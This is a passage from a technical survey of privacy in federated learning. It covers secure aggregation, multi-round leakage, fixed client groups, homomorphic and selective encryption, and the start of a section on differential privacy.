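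Flamingo also limits a malicious server to one sum per round. Ma and colleagues report that, with Bell and colleagues' protocol, a malicious server could divide 5,000 clients into two groups and learn each group's sum if a fifth of the clients dropped out and another fifth colluded. Two sums from the same round give the server an extra equation, with no drift in the client models between them. With the same rates of dropout and collusion, Flamingo's single sum covers at least 60% of the chosen clients.

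In the committee-based protocol of Mehmood and colleagues, each client outside the committee splits its update into encrypted shares, one for each committee member. The members add up the shares they receive, and the server combines enough of their totals to recover the sum of the updates, even if some members have dropped out. With 100,000 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the protocol was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier one. But committee members download far more data than other clients. With a million clients and a million entries, each member would download over 12 GB per round in the fastest configuration. A larger committee could reduce this to about 269 MB, and the protocol would still be three times as fast as the earlier one.

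Zhou's two-server design needs only one upload per user in each round, and the computation takes about 18 milliseconds for a user with 20,000 parameters. The protocol tolerates any number of dropouts and sets no minimum number of participants. If only one user's upload arrives, the next global model is that user's local model, and every other user can read it.

None of these designs limits what an observer can learn by combining sums from different rounds. They differ mainly in who can combine them.

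| Design | Who can read each round's sum | Who knows which clients it includes |
|---|---|---|
| One server, with clients who help remove masks | The server, and clients through the next global model | The server and its helpers |
| A committee of clients that adds up shares | The server, and clients through the next global model | The server |
| Two servers that must not collude | All users, and any server that colludes with one | Both servers |

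*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* describes the only recent protocol discussed here that withholds part of the sum. Clients add extra masks to the non-zero entries of their updates, and the helpers remove these masks only from entries to which at least a threshold number of clients contributed, so a rare name that only one client typed would stay hidden. To guard against clients colluding with the server, the helpers raise the threshold by the number of possible colluders.

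In a test with 256 clients and updates of 5 million entries, the method protected 10% of the entries. Compared with Flamingo, it added 1.6 seconds of computation per round for a user and 6 seconds for the server, and increased users' communication by 21%. In a test with 100 clients, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point at most when all clients had similar data. It fell by up to 5 points when each client had only two of the ten digits and the threshold was 20 or 30, because fewer clients then contributed to the same entries.

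The protocol itself weakens privacy, because each client tells the server which protected entries of its update are non-zero. The researchers think this poses only a small risk of an attacker reconstructing a client's data, but they don't try to prevent attackers from inferring properties of that data. In a keyboard model, the positions of the non-zero entries could show which words a particular client typed. Ordinary secure aggregation hides this information.

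The threshold also applies to each round separately. Suppose it is two, and A, B and C all contribute to an entry in one round, while only A and B contribute in the next. Both sums meet the threshold, so the server receives both. If the updates have hardly changed, it can subtract the second sum from the first to estimate C's value.

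## Selecting clients in fixed groups

A server can combine sums from different rounds to isolate a client only if that client's participation differs from everyone else's. An operator can prevent this by dividing the clients into groups whose members always take part together or not at all. In the paper that presented their attack, So and colleagues also proposed this defence, called Multi-RoundSecAgg. It changes only how the server picks clients, so an operator can combine it with existing secure aggregation protocols.

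### Eight clients in four groups

The operator first chooses a group size T (in this section, T is not the number of rounds). With N clients in total and K per round, there are N/T groups, and the server picks K/T of them each round. Suppose there are eight clients, A to H, four take part each round, and T is 2. The groups are AB, CD, EF and GH, and the server can pick two of them in six ways.

| Selection | Participants |
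|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, G, H |
| 4 | C, D, E, F |
| 5 | C, D, G, H |
| 6 | E, F, G, H |

If the updates stay constant, the server can find the total of A's and B's updates by adding the sums from selections 1 and 2, subtracting the sum from selection 4 and halving the result. It can find the totals for the other pairs in a similar way. But it can't separate the two updates within a pair, because raising A's update by any amount and lowering B's by the same amount leaves all six sums unchanged.

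This holds for any calculation on the sums, including non-linear ones, even if the updates change from round to round. If the server weights clients by dataset size, it learns each pair's weighted total and combined number of examples, but not each member's share of either.

### What the guarantee requires

So and colleagues define a guarantee that applies to any way of selecting clients. They assume the worst case, in which updates never change. Whenever the server scales the sums from different rounds and adds them, any non-zero result must have the form

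a₁ · (sum over S₁) + a₂ · (sum over S₂) + … + aₙ · (sum over Sₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are non-overlapping sets of clients, each "sum over" adds up the updates of one set, and the multipliers a₁ to aₙ are not zero. The guarantee is T if every set contains at least T clients. With a guarantee of 2, the server might learn three times the sum of A's and B's updates minus the sum of C's and D's, but it could not learn A's update plus twice B's.

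A weaker version requires only that every non-zero result include at least T clients, so it permits a result such as 100 times A's update plus B's. So and colleagues used this version to measure exposure under random selection. Fixed groups meet the stricter version, because clients in the same group always participate in the same rounds and therefore get the same multiplier.

So and colleagues also prove that only selecting clients in groups can meet this requirement. Suppose the server multiplies each round's sum by a different random number and adds the results. A client's multiplier is the sum of the random numbers for the rounds it joined, so two clients with different attendance will almost certainly have different multipliers. Since at least T clients must share every multiplier, each client that ever takes part must have the same attendance as at least T − 1 others.

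There can therefore be at most N/T groups, and at most K/T of them fit into a round. Multi-RoundSecAgg offers as many selections as there are ways to choose K/T groups from N/T. If K is no more than half of N, no scheme with this guarantee can offer more. An operator who wants more flexibility has to accept a weaker guarantee or smaller groups.

### Which groups take part

At the start of a round, the server checks which clients are available and finds the selections whose members are all available. If there are none, it skips the round. If all clients are equally reliable, it picks one of these selections at random. If some clients are more reliable than others, it finds the available client that has taken part least often and picks a selection that includes it, if there is one.

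The aim is for all clients to take part equally often in the long run. The proof by So and colleagues uses a symmetry argument, which works only if every group is equally likely to be complete. A group of six clients that each drop out half the time is complete in only about 1.6% of rounds, so it can't take part more often than that, however strongly the selection rule favours it.

Large groups are often incomplete even when clients are fairly reliable. If each client is absent with probability p, a group of T clients is complete with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With 30% dropout, a group of three is complete 34% of the time and a group of 12 is complete 1.4% of the time. The server either gets K clients or skips the round, so the average number of clients per round is K times the probability that at least K/T groups are complete.

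### The cost with 120 clients

So and colleagues tested the scheme with 120 clients, 12 per round, and dropout rates from 10% to 50%. The clients trained the image network VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the table, the share of rounds that go ahead comes from the formula above, assuming every client drops out 30% of the time. The last two columns give the measured accuracy.

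| Selection | Possible selections | Rounds that go ahead | Accuracy, evenly spread data | Accuracy, unevenly spread data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 10¹⁶ | Nearly all | 49.15% | 44.32% |
| Random, favouring clients that have taken part least | About 10¹⁶ | Nearly all | 50.06% | 47.11% |
| Groups, T = 3 | About 91,000 | Nearly all | 50.22% | 47.06% |
| Groups, T = 4 | 4,060 | 99% | 49.43% | 46.99% |
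| Groups, T = 6 | 190 | 70% | 42.89% | 39.57% |
| Full partition, T = 12 | 10 | 13% | 25.73% | 22.32% |

Groups of three or four therefore barely reduce accuracy. Their small lead over random selection on unevenly spread data probably comes from the fairness rule, since random selection with a similar rule does equally well. The rule matters most when clients hold different kinds of data. When each client had only one digit from MNIST, accuracy was 85.79% with random selection, 94.04% with the rule alone and 94.16% with groups of three.

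How much larger groups reduce accuracy depends on the task. On CIFAR-10 with evenly spread data, groups of six reached 65.01%, about the same as random selection at 64.64%, while full partition reached 55.70%. In a test with 24 clients per round, full partition failed to train the model because it needed all 24 clients in a group to be present at once. With 30% dropout, at least one of the five groups is complete in only about one round in a thousand.

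Longer training could make up much of this loss. For equally reliable clients and a simpler class of models than neural networks, So and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the share of rounds that go ahead. To reach the same bound as random selection, training needs about 1.4 times as many rounds if 70% go ahead, and nearly eight times as many if 13% do.

Institutions can further reduce the drawback of grouping by letting every group whose members are all online take part, rather than requiring a fixed number of clients. The guarantee still holds because it requires only that members of a group always take part in the same rounds. Suppose 30 hospitals form groups of three and each hospital is offline for 5% of rounds. On average, about 26 hospitals would take part in a round, compared with 28.5 without groups.

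### Looser rules that allow more selections

*On Multi-Round Privacy in Federated Learning* proposes a guarantee between the two versions above. For T = 2, no client's multiplier may exceed the sum of the other clients' multipliers, ignoring signs. This rules out B's update plus 100 times A's, but allows A's update minus E's.

The poster's scheme, half partitioning, allows more selections than fixed groups. With six clients and four per round, fixed pairs allow three selections and half partitioning allows nine, each with two clients from A, C and E and two from B, D and F. The server can't recover any individual client's update from the sums of the selected clients' updates alone, because adding the same amount to the updates of A, C and E and subtracting it from those of B, D and F leaves every sum unchanged.

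However, the scheme can fail completely if the server learns one client's update. Subtracting the sum for B, C, D and E from the sum for A, B, C and D gives A's update minus E's. If A colludes by sharing its update, the server can calculate E's, and similar subtractions reveal everyone else's. With fixed pairs, A could expose only B. The extra selections are therefore not worth the risk if any client might collude. The poster also leaves tests against gradient inversion for later work.

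*PAUSE* (2025) sets a privacy budget for each round instead of using fixed groups. The budget is designed to keep total leakage below a chosen limit however long training lasts. When selecting clients, the server weighs this budget against communication delays and how much the clients would improve the model.

### What a group's sum still reveals

Fixed groups limit how finely the server can separate clients, but a group's sum still contains information about its members' data. In a round with 12 clients in groups of three, secure aggregation hides each client's update in a sum of 12. If updates hardly change between rounds and the server can separate the groups, each update is hidden in a sum of only three.

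The server can also estimate a member's update by dividing the group's sum by T. When So and colleagues tested this with 40 clients grouped in pairs, the estimate's squared error averaged 0.78 times the squared length of the true update.

How good this estimate is depends on how similar the members are. If their updates are equally long and the angle between any two has cosine c, the error is

(1 − 1/T)(1 − c)

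If a pair's updates are unrelated, c is 0 and the error is 0.5. An error of 0.78 would mean that c is about −0.56, so the two updates partly cancel. This is plausible late in training for clients with different classes, because their updates then move the global model in opposing directions, although unequal update lengths and drift also affect the error.

If members have similar data and c is 0.9, the error for a pair is only 0.05, so the estimate is off by about 22% of the update's length. Groups of six would raise the error only to 0.083, so bigger groups give little extra protection in this case. The 0.78 figure therefore applies to favourable conditions, and it would be unsafe to expect the same for three branches of one hospital chain.

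Operators should group clients with dissimilar data, but this can conflict with keeping groups complete. Phones that charge at the same hours are more likely to be available together, but their owners are also more likely to share a time zone and a language.

Some attacks don't require the server to separate group members. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents one in which a malicious server alters the model's parameters so that it can recover clients' training data exactly. Given enough rounds, the attack could do this from averages over many clients, so grouping clients would not protect their data, though it might hide which member each example came from. The paper recommends that clients add noise to their own updates, the only robust defence it identifies.

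### Members who collude

If T − 1 of a group's T members give the server their updates, the server can subtract those updates from the group's sum to get the last member's update. No secure aggregation protocol can prevent this, so the security proof in *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) treats a single honest user as a separate case.

With groups of three, two colluders are enough to recover the third member's model, provided the server can separate that group's sum from the others. With full partition, it takes 11 colluders when 12 clients take part, but each round contains only one group, so drift doesn't protect the last member.

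If 10% of a large population colludes and the operator assigns groups at random, the chance that all the other members of a client's group are colluders is about 10% in pairs, 1% in groups of three and 0.001% in groups of six. These odds are unreliable if the server assigns the groups, because it can group a chosen client with fake ones. To hide each update among at least three honest clients even if two members of the group collude, the operator needs groups of five.

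### When the server ignores the groups

So and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the selection rule. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) showed that a server that breaks the rule can isolate a client in two rounds. The server selects the victim with several other clients in one round, then only the other clients in the next. It either sends out the same global model both times or waits until training has settled, so that the difference between the two sums of local models is close to the victim's local model.

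The test used CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, six per round, after the model had converged. The server used the approximate local model to predict which photographs the victim had trained on. Its predictions were right 74% of the time on average and 92% for one class, compared with 50% for guessing.

Clients can prevent this if they can check the selection. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the remaining clients receive a list of who else is in the round. Each client could compare that list with a published list of groups and refuse to help remove the masks if any group is incomplete. The published list would have to identify members by registered keys so that the server couldn't invent them.

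Most work on verifiable selection instead makes sure the server chooses clients at random. In the protocol of Nguyen and colleagues, clients take random numbers from a blockchain, a public record that the server can't alter. Each client combines them with its secret key to find out whether it is selected, and produces a proof of the result that others can check.

*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses similar proofs to stop a server from filling rounds with colluding clients. Even if 99% of 100,000 clients are honest, the other 1,000 could fill a round of a few hundred. Lotto keeps the colluders' share of each round close to their share of the population, and lengthens rounds by less than 10%.

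These designs make it hard to target a client, but they don't stop So and colleagues' attack because they still select individuals at random. The protocol in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* also selects clients this way. *Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol, treats the choice of clients across rounds as a separate risk and cites So and colleagues' groups as a remedy.

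An operator could combine the two defences by using public randomness to select whole groups, though no published system appears to do so. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if selection depends on registered keys and a known rule, colluding clients can wait until everyone else has registered, then try many keys until one gives a favourable result. They could get into a victim's group the same way, so the operator should draw the random numbers that assign clients to groups only after registration closes.

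### Clients who vanish or leave

In So and colleagues' model, clients drop out before the server makes its selection. Real clients can also drop out afterwards. Secure aggregation protocols that tolerate dropouts, including the one in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2026), then give the server the sum for the remaining clients. That sum can include only part of a group, in which case the group's members no longer have all participated in the same rounds.

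If each of 12 selected clients has a 5% chance of dropping out during a round, at least one will drop out in 46% of rounds. The server should then leave out that client's whole group, even if the other members' uploads have arrived. In the masking scheme of Bonawitz and colleagues, it can do this by listing those members as dropped out too. Their private masks stay in place, so their updates remain hidden, and clients that check the list will see only complete groups.

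Requiring a minimum number of participants does not replace this rule. In *Setup Once, Secure Always*, which lets users join and leave, intermediate servers pass on their results only if at least a set number of users took part, but two rounds can both meet this minimum and still differ by a single client.

Permanent departures are harder to handle. Suppose clients A and B form one group, C and D form another, and D leaves. If C joins A and B, the server can estimate C's update by subtracting the earlier total for A and B from the new group's total. If C is instead paired with a newcomer, E, the server has one total for C and D and another for C and E. It can't isolate any client's update from these totals alone, but if E colludes, it can find C's update and then D's. To keep the strict guarantee, the operator must group newcomers only with each other and exclude C. A less cautious operator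 could let C return once its update has changed enough that the old totals no longer help the server.

When the clients are institutions, encryption can enforce a fixed group. *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* describes a mode in which a committee gives the server the sum of the users' keys once, and the users reuse those keys for many rounds. The server can decrypt the total for exactly that set of users, so in effect the whole federation is one group. But if even one hospital goes offline, the others can't complete the round without a new setup.

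## Encrypting the global model so that the server cannot read it

Secure aggregation lets the server see the sum of each round's updates, but model encryption hides the sum as well. Clients encrypt their models with a key that the server doesn't have, and the server combines the encrypted models and returns the result without being able to read it. In the equation S = PU + Z, the server still knows the participation matrix P, but it can't solve for U because it can't read S.

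An encrypted model is usable only if someone can decrypt it, so the protection depends on who holds the key and what they decrypt with it.

### Adding numbers without reading them

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. An additively homomorphic scheme supports addition, which is most of what federated averaging needs.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 5, 12 and 7 and share the secret key 37. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000. To encrypt its update, each client picks a random number a, calculates b = 37a + update, and sends a and b to the server.

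| Client | Update | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 214 | 923 |
| B | 12 | 530 | 622 |
| C | 7 | 871 | 234 |
| Server's totals | | 615 | 779 |

The server adds up the last two columns and sends the totals to the clients. The clients multiply 615 by 37, which gives 755 modulo 1,000, and subtract this from 779 to get 24, the sum of the updates. The server can't do this without the key.

This toy version is easy to break because anyone who learns C's update can solve for the key. Real schemes replace a and the key with thousands of numbers and add a small random error to b, so no known method can find the key in a realistic time. They also have a public key, which clients can use to encrypt but not to decrypt.

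The errors make the result slightly inexact, so clients first scale up their values to make the errors relatively smaller. If A, B and C multiply their updates by 10 and add errors of 1, −1 and 2, the decrypted total is 242, which gives 24.2 after dividing by 10, instead of 24. CKKS, a scheme named after its four inventors, produces approximate results of this kind. It suits model parameters because they are real numbers and small errors in them do little harm. It also packs thousands of parameters into one ciphertext (encrypted message). BFV, a related scheme, is exact but works only with whole numbers.

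### One encrypted round

Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues (2025), in *BlindFL*, combined CKKS with a separate key distributor. A round has five steps:

1. The key distributor creates a new pair of keys and gives the clients the public key.
2. Each client trains the current global model, which it can read, and encrypts the result.
3. The client sends the encrypted parameters to the server, along with its number of training examples, which it doesn't encrypt.
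4. The server multiplies each encrypted model by the client's number of examples, adds up the results, divides by the total number of examples and sends the encrypted average to the clients.
5. The server tells the key distributor that it has finished. The distributor gives the clients the secret key, and they decrypt the new global model.

The table shows what encryption cost with ten clients when each sent its whole model.

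| | LeNet-5, handwritten digits | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 545,546 | 284,426 |
| Upload per client, plain | 2.2 MB | 1.2 MB |
| Upload per client, encrypted | 59.8 MB | 122.7 MB |
| Server time, plain | 1.8 s | 12.4 s |
| Server time, encrypted | 139 s | 277 s |
| Accuracy, plain | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy, encrypted | 98.8% | 79.4% |

Encryption hardly affected accuracy. Although ResNet-20 has fewer parameters than LeNet-5, it needed a bigger upload because the system encrypted each of its 128 parameter arrays separately. A ciphertext has room for 8,192 numbers at these settings, so the small arrays left most of the space empty. Packing all of ResNet-20's parameters together would take only 35 ciphertexts.

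To reduce upload size and server time, Gronberg and colleagues had each client send only some of its arrays. When five of the ten clients supplied each array, the LeNet-5 upload fell to 29.9 MB and the server's time to 76 seconds, while accuracy stayed at 98.7%. The researchers also recommend this as protection against curious clients, because in their tests gradient inversion recovered much less from part of an update than from all of it.

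Over many rounds, however, this method could expose clients. Even if all ten clients take part in every round, each array comes from a changing set of five, which gives an observer the varied combinations that So and colleagues' attack requires. A server and one client working together would have both the decrypted averages and the record of who supplied each array. Alone, the server can't read the averages, and a client knows only its own assignments. In the tests with two clients, each array came from only one of them, so the other could read it directly after decryption.

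### Who holds the key

When all clients share one secret key, a single client that passes it to the server lets the server decrypt every upload and read each client's model individually. With secure aggregation, that client could only help the server subtract one update from the sum. A shared key is therefore weaker than secure aggregation against a server that has an accomplice or can enrol a fake client. If the keys change every round, as in Gronberg and colleagues' scheme, a leaked key exposes only one round, but anyone who recorded that round's uploads can decrypt them with it.

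Multiparty encryption avoids this by never assembling the key. In the example above, A, B and C could hold the shares 10, 15 and 12, which add up to 37. Each multiplies 615 by its share, giving 150, 225 and 380 modulo 1,000. The results add up to the 755 that the parties must subtract from 779. Real schemes add noise to each result so that it doesn't reveal the share.

All the clients must then be online to decrypt anything. If 100 clients are each available 95% of the time, independently, all 100 are available at once only 0.6% of the time. A threshold key requires only a set number of shares, such as 67 out of 100, but any 67 colluding clients could then decrypt everyone's uploads.

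| Key arrangement | Clients needed to decrypt | What one colluding client can give the server |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Any one | Every client's model |
| Threshold key | A set number | The global models it can read |
| Multiparty key | All | The global models it can read |

Splitting the key therefore doesn't stop a client from forwarding the decrypted global models. The server can calculate the sums from these, and it already has the participation matrix.

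The server may not need an accomplice to read the global model. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, point out that xMK-CKKS, an earlier scheme with separate client keys, lets the server see the global model. Like secure aggregation, the encryption then hides individual uploads but not their sums. A server that departs from the protocol could also ask clients to decrypt one client's upload instead of the average, and the clients couldn't tell the difference from the ciphertext alone.

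### Smaller uploads, slower servers

Hybrid encryption makes uploads smaller but requires more computation on the server. The client encrypts its update with a fast conventional cipher, whose output is compact, and uses homomorphic encryption only for the cipher's key. The server then runs the cipher's decryption procedure on the encrypted data, which produces a homomorphic encryption of the update without revealing the key or the update to the server.

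In *Federated Learning*, Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested this with the PASTA cipher and the BFV scheme. Twelve clients, four per round, trained a network to classify handwritten digits. The network had about 8,000 parameters, each rounded to an 8-bit integer.

| | No encryption | BFV only | PASTA and BFV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Client time | – | 17.9 s | 12.5 s |
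| Server time per round | – | 0.09 s | 5,804 s |

The hybrid scheme cut uploads by a factor of more than 2,000 compared with BFV alone. Downloads stayed the same size, so total traffic only halved.

The factor of 2,000 is also due more to the large BFV uploads than to the hybrid scheme. A follow-up paper, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026), reports a hybrid upload of about 1.79 MB per client, nearly all of it the encrypted PASTA key. Without encryption, 8,000 parameters take up about 32 KB. With the CKKS settings from *BlindFL*, they would fit into a single ciphertext of about 0.8 MB.

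The hybrid scheme should save more traffic with larger models, because the encrypted key stays the same size and each extra parameter adds only a few bytes, compared with nearly 100 bytes in CKKS. But the server's work grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The server needed 1,451 seconds per client for 8,000 parameters, so at the same speed LeNet-5, with 545,546 parameters, would take about 27 hours per client in every round. Processing parts of the model in parallel could shorten this. The scheme also uses whole-number arithmetic, in which totals that exceed its range wrap around. At the settings tested, this meant that the number of clients in a round times the number of data batches per client could not exceed 256, and the test used 252.

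All the clients in this system share one BFV key, so a client that intercepts another's upload can decrypt the PASTA key and then the update. Costa and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, the client adds a random mask to its PASTA key before encrypting it, and the server, which knows the mask, subtracts it from the encrypted value. In the other, the client encrypts the encrypted key again with RSA, and only the server can remove this second layer. Removing the mask took 0.0014 seconds per client, and removing the RSA layer took 12 to 19 seconds. Accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 98.4%.

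Properly configured TLS would also keep clients from reading each other's uploads. Neither remedy helps if a client gives the server the shared BFV key, and both papers assume this won't happen.

### Disguising the model with a random code

Hayati and colleagues propose disguising the model with random linear transformations, instead of conventional encryption, to stop a server from recovering local models from several intermediate global models. Their evidence for this threat comes from So and colleagues' paper, whose attack needs nearly constant updates.

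The scheme borrows from control theory the idea of immersion, which means embedding one system in a larger one that behaves in the same way. The server turns the model w into a slightly longer list of numbers:

w̃ = Π₁w + N₁r

The matrix Π₁ mixes the parameters, and r is fresh random noise in each round. A decoding matrix Π₁ᴸ reverses the mixing, so Π₁ᴸΠ₁ = I. The server chooses N₁ so that decoding also removes the noise, which means Π₁ᴸN₁ = 0. An ordinary training step subtracts some adjustment g(w) from the model. Clients instead apply

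w̃ ← w̃ − Π₁ g(Π₁ᴸw̃)

The coded model then changes exactly in step with the real one, a property called invariance.

Suppose the model is the single number 10. The server encodes it as two numbers, 20 and 10, and adds noise of 500 to both, giving 520 and 510. To decode a pair, the server subtracts the second number from the first. One client's training would lower the model by 3, so the client subtracts 6 from the first number and 3 from the second, giving 514 and 507, which decode to 7. Another client's result is 518 and 509, which decode to 9. A separate party, the aggregator, averages the two pairs to get 516 and 508, which the server decodes to 8.

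In this basic version, the server can read every global model. In an extended version, the aggregator prevents this by adding a second code to the average before passing it on. The server can still remove and reapply its own code, but it now gets a pair such as 208 and 216 instead of 8. The clients can remove the second code, in this case by subtracting 208 from 216.

| Party | What it receives | What it knows |
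|---|---|---|
| Server | The average, under the aggregator's code | Its own code |
| Aggregator | Each client's model, under the server's code | Its own code |
| Clients | The global model, under both codes | The training rule and how to remove the aggregator's code |

Hayati and colleagues claim that nobody can read the real local or intermediate global models, and that each coded number can have any desired level of differential privacy without loss of accuracy. In their tests, ten clients trained three networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with almost the same accuracy as in ordinary federated learning. The extra time was negligible for a network with 199,210 parameters but grew for larger networks. The tests didn't include any attacks.

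The privacy claim is doubtful because a client must calculate Π₁ᴸw̃, the real global model, to apply the training rule. In the example, it has to work out 520 − 510 = 10 before it can find the adjustment. A curious client can therefore read the real model from its own calculation.

The guarantee for each coded number doesn't protect the numbers jointly. Neither 520 nor 510 reveals much alone, but anyone who has the decoding rule can recover the exact model from both. All clients also start each round with the same noise, so the aggregator can remove it by subtracting one client's coded model from another's. In the example, this leaves −4 and −2, the difference between the two clients' models multiplied by Π₁. A client that colludes with the aggregator can supply Π₁ and the decoding rule, which exposes everyone's local model.

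The second code has a similar weakness. The tests used two numbers per parameter, in which case the noise always changes them in the same ratio. A server with hundreds of thousands of such pairs could probably estimate this ratio and cancel the noise, which would leave it with the global model multiplied by one unknown constant. Operators shouldn't treat the scheme as a substitute for encryption until it has withstood attacks of this kind.

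### Training on a model that nobody can read

In *BlindFL* and the hybrid schemes, clients decrypt the global model in every round. Yıldırım and colleagues propose keeping it encrypted from everyone throughout training. Clients hold shares of a multiparty key and train on the encrypted model using their own readable data, so they can't read even their own local models. Training runs as follows:

1. The server sends the encrypted global model to a few clients.
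2. Each trains it without decrypting it and returns an encrypted local model.
3. The server computes the encrypted weighted average, from which the next round continues.
4. If the clients want to inspect the model, the server makes a copy, adds random noise and asks all the clients to decrypt the copy together.

The noise affects only the copy, so it doesn't build up in the model as it does when clients add noise to every update. The final model also gets noise before the clients decrypt it, so anyone can query it without limit once it is released. An earlier system, POSEIDON, keeps even the final model encrypted and adds noise to each prediction, so every query uses up some privacy.

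The experiments simulated federated training of a small image network on the handwriting of 100 people, with five people taking part in each of 500 rounds. The comparison method added noise to every client's update. In the table, lower is better for both the test loss and the privacy parameter ε.

| Method | Noise level | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every update | 0.02 | 1.00 | 9.13 |
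| Encrypted, every model inspected | 0.02 | 0.86 | 8.43 |
| Encrypted, final model only | 0.02 | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| Noise in every update | 0.07 | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| Encrypted, final model only | 0.07 | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Encrypted training gave a better model and stronger estimated privacy at both noise levels. But the ε values are estimated from how well particular attacks worked. They are not guarantees, and a stronger attack could raise them.

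Inspecting the global model less often should also hinder client-model reconstruction, although the experiments didn't test this. If clients see only every tenth model, the difference between two copies combines ten rounds of average updates and contains the noise from both copies. An observer gets a tenth as many equations, and each is less accurate. Late in training, when the model hardly changes, clients who see every model could average successive copies to remove some of the noise.

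The server knows the noise it added, so it can recover the exact global model by colluding with a client. To prevent this, Yıldırım and colleagues suggest that all 100 clients contribute encrypted noise, including those not taking part in the round. If 99 of them collude with the server, they can subtract their own noise, but the honest client's share remains. If the datasets are of equal size, that share is a tenth of the noise an honest server would have added.

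The main obstacle is the computation that encryption requires. The researchers trained the models unencrypted because their privacy estimates needed 4,000 training runs. They separately simulated CKKS's rounding errors and the approximations it needs for operations it can't perform directly. These slightly worsened the model early in training and made a negligible difference later. But the simulation gives little information about running time, and Yıldırım and colleagues cite a report that training one image network on CIFAR-10 under encryption took up to a week. The method is therefore more plausible for a few institutions with small models than for phones.

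### Encrypting only part of each update

Selective encryption saves work by encrypting only the entries of an update that reveal the most about the training data. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* compared several ways of choosing these entries. In its tests, the attacker knew the global model and could read every unencrypted entry. Each update was the gradient of a single example, which is the easiest case for the attacker.

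Choosing the largest gradient entries worked best overall and required no extra computation. For two image networks, encrypting 20% of the entries was enough to make the reconstructed photographs clearly different from the originals. Defending against an attack that searches for matching text required encrypting 10% of the entries for the language model GPT-2 and 40% for BERT. An algebraic attack on GPT-2 failed when only 1% of the entries were encrypted.

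Some plausible choices of which parameters to encrypt failed. When GPT-2's attention layers, about 23% of its parameters, were encrypted, the searching attack still recovered text with a word-overlap score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers considered text protected only at 0.2 or below. Encrypting the largest model parameters stopped the algebraic attack but not the searching ones. The tests used ten photographs and a handful of sentences from each collection, so the percentages are a rough guide rather than safe limits.

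These results cover gradient inversion but not the disclosure of the client's model. If a client encrypts 20% of its update, the server can read the other 80% from the upload in every round, without having to separate it from a sum. Ordinary secure aggregation would better protect a company that wants to hide its model from competitors or the operator. If each client encrypts its own largest entries, the positions of those entries may also reveal something about the client's data, such as which words the user typed.

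### What the server can no longer check

A server that can't read the global model can't test its accuracy, decide when to stop training or look for harmful updates. Even honest clients can send harmful updates if their data is mislabelled or biased. Checks on encrypted updates are possible in principle but add to an already heavy computation. The server also can't use PROLIN's method of identifying saboteurs, which needs readable sums.

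In the system by Correia and colleagues, clients test the global model in the server's place. They decrypt it, try it on their own data and send the server their accuracy figures unencrypted. These figures show whether training is working, provided the clients report honestly. Despite the encryption, they also let the server rank clients by the quality of their data, as Pejó and Biczók did.

Clients can still read every global model they decrypt. A hospital that joins every round can therefore attempt So and colleagues' attack if it knows who else took part. Correia and colleagues' system makes this easier. BFV can't divide, so the server sends clients the weighted total and the number of training examples, and the clients do the division. They therefore get the exact sums, apart from rounding, and can solve for the sizes of the other clients' datasets.

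Encrypting the global model and letting clients decrypt it therefore suits a federation whose members trust each other more than they trust the server's operator. Among competing companies, it could reveal the global models to the observers they most want to exclude. Fixed groups would still limit how far those observers could separate the client models, because the groups restrict which sums are formed, regardless of who reads them.

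## Adding noise to updates and participation records

Adding noise makes the sums themselves inexact for everyone who reads them. But a small amount only delays an observer who keeps watching over many rounds. Differential privacy is a way to calculate how much noise a whole training run needs.

### Protecting a client or a single record

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit of data. A randomised training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

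Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much more likely a result can be with one dataset than with the other, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. If an attacker initially thinks D and D′ are equally likely and δ is negligible, seeing the result can make the attacker at most 73% sure of the right dataset when ε is 1, but up to 99.3% sure when ε is 5. Guidance from the US standards institute NIST treats an ε of 1 or less as strong privacy, according to *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025).

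D and D′ differ in one training example under record-level privacy and in all of one client's data under client-level privacy. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) notes that record-level privacy may be unsuitable when each client is a person with many records.

This distinction matters for institutions too, because client models can be reconstructed. A hospital's update may depend on 50,000 scans and hardly change if one is replaced, so a record-level guarantee can hold even if an observer learns the update almost exactly. That may be enough for patients who have one scan each, but it doesn't stop competitors from obtaining the hospital's model.

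*DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024) uses a client-level definition that changes a client's data in every round it joins, but not which rounds it joins. The definition covers what the client contributed but does not guarantee that the timing of its participation is hidden.

### Clipping and Gaussian noise

Before adding noise, each client clips its update, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit ζ:

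clip(u) = u · min(1, ζ / ‖u‖)

With a limit of ζ = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). Changing all of a client's data can then change a round's sum by at most 2ζ, which happens when the old and new updates both have length ζ and point in opposite directions. The second step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ · 2ζ to every entry.

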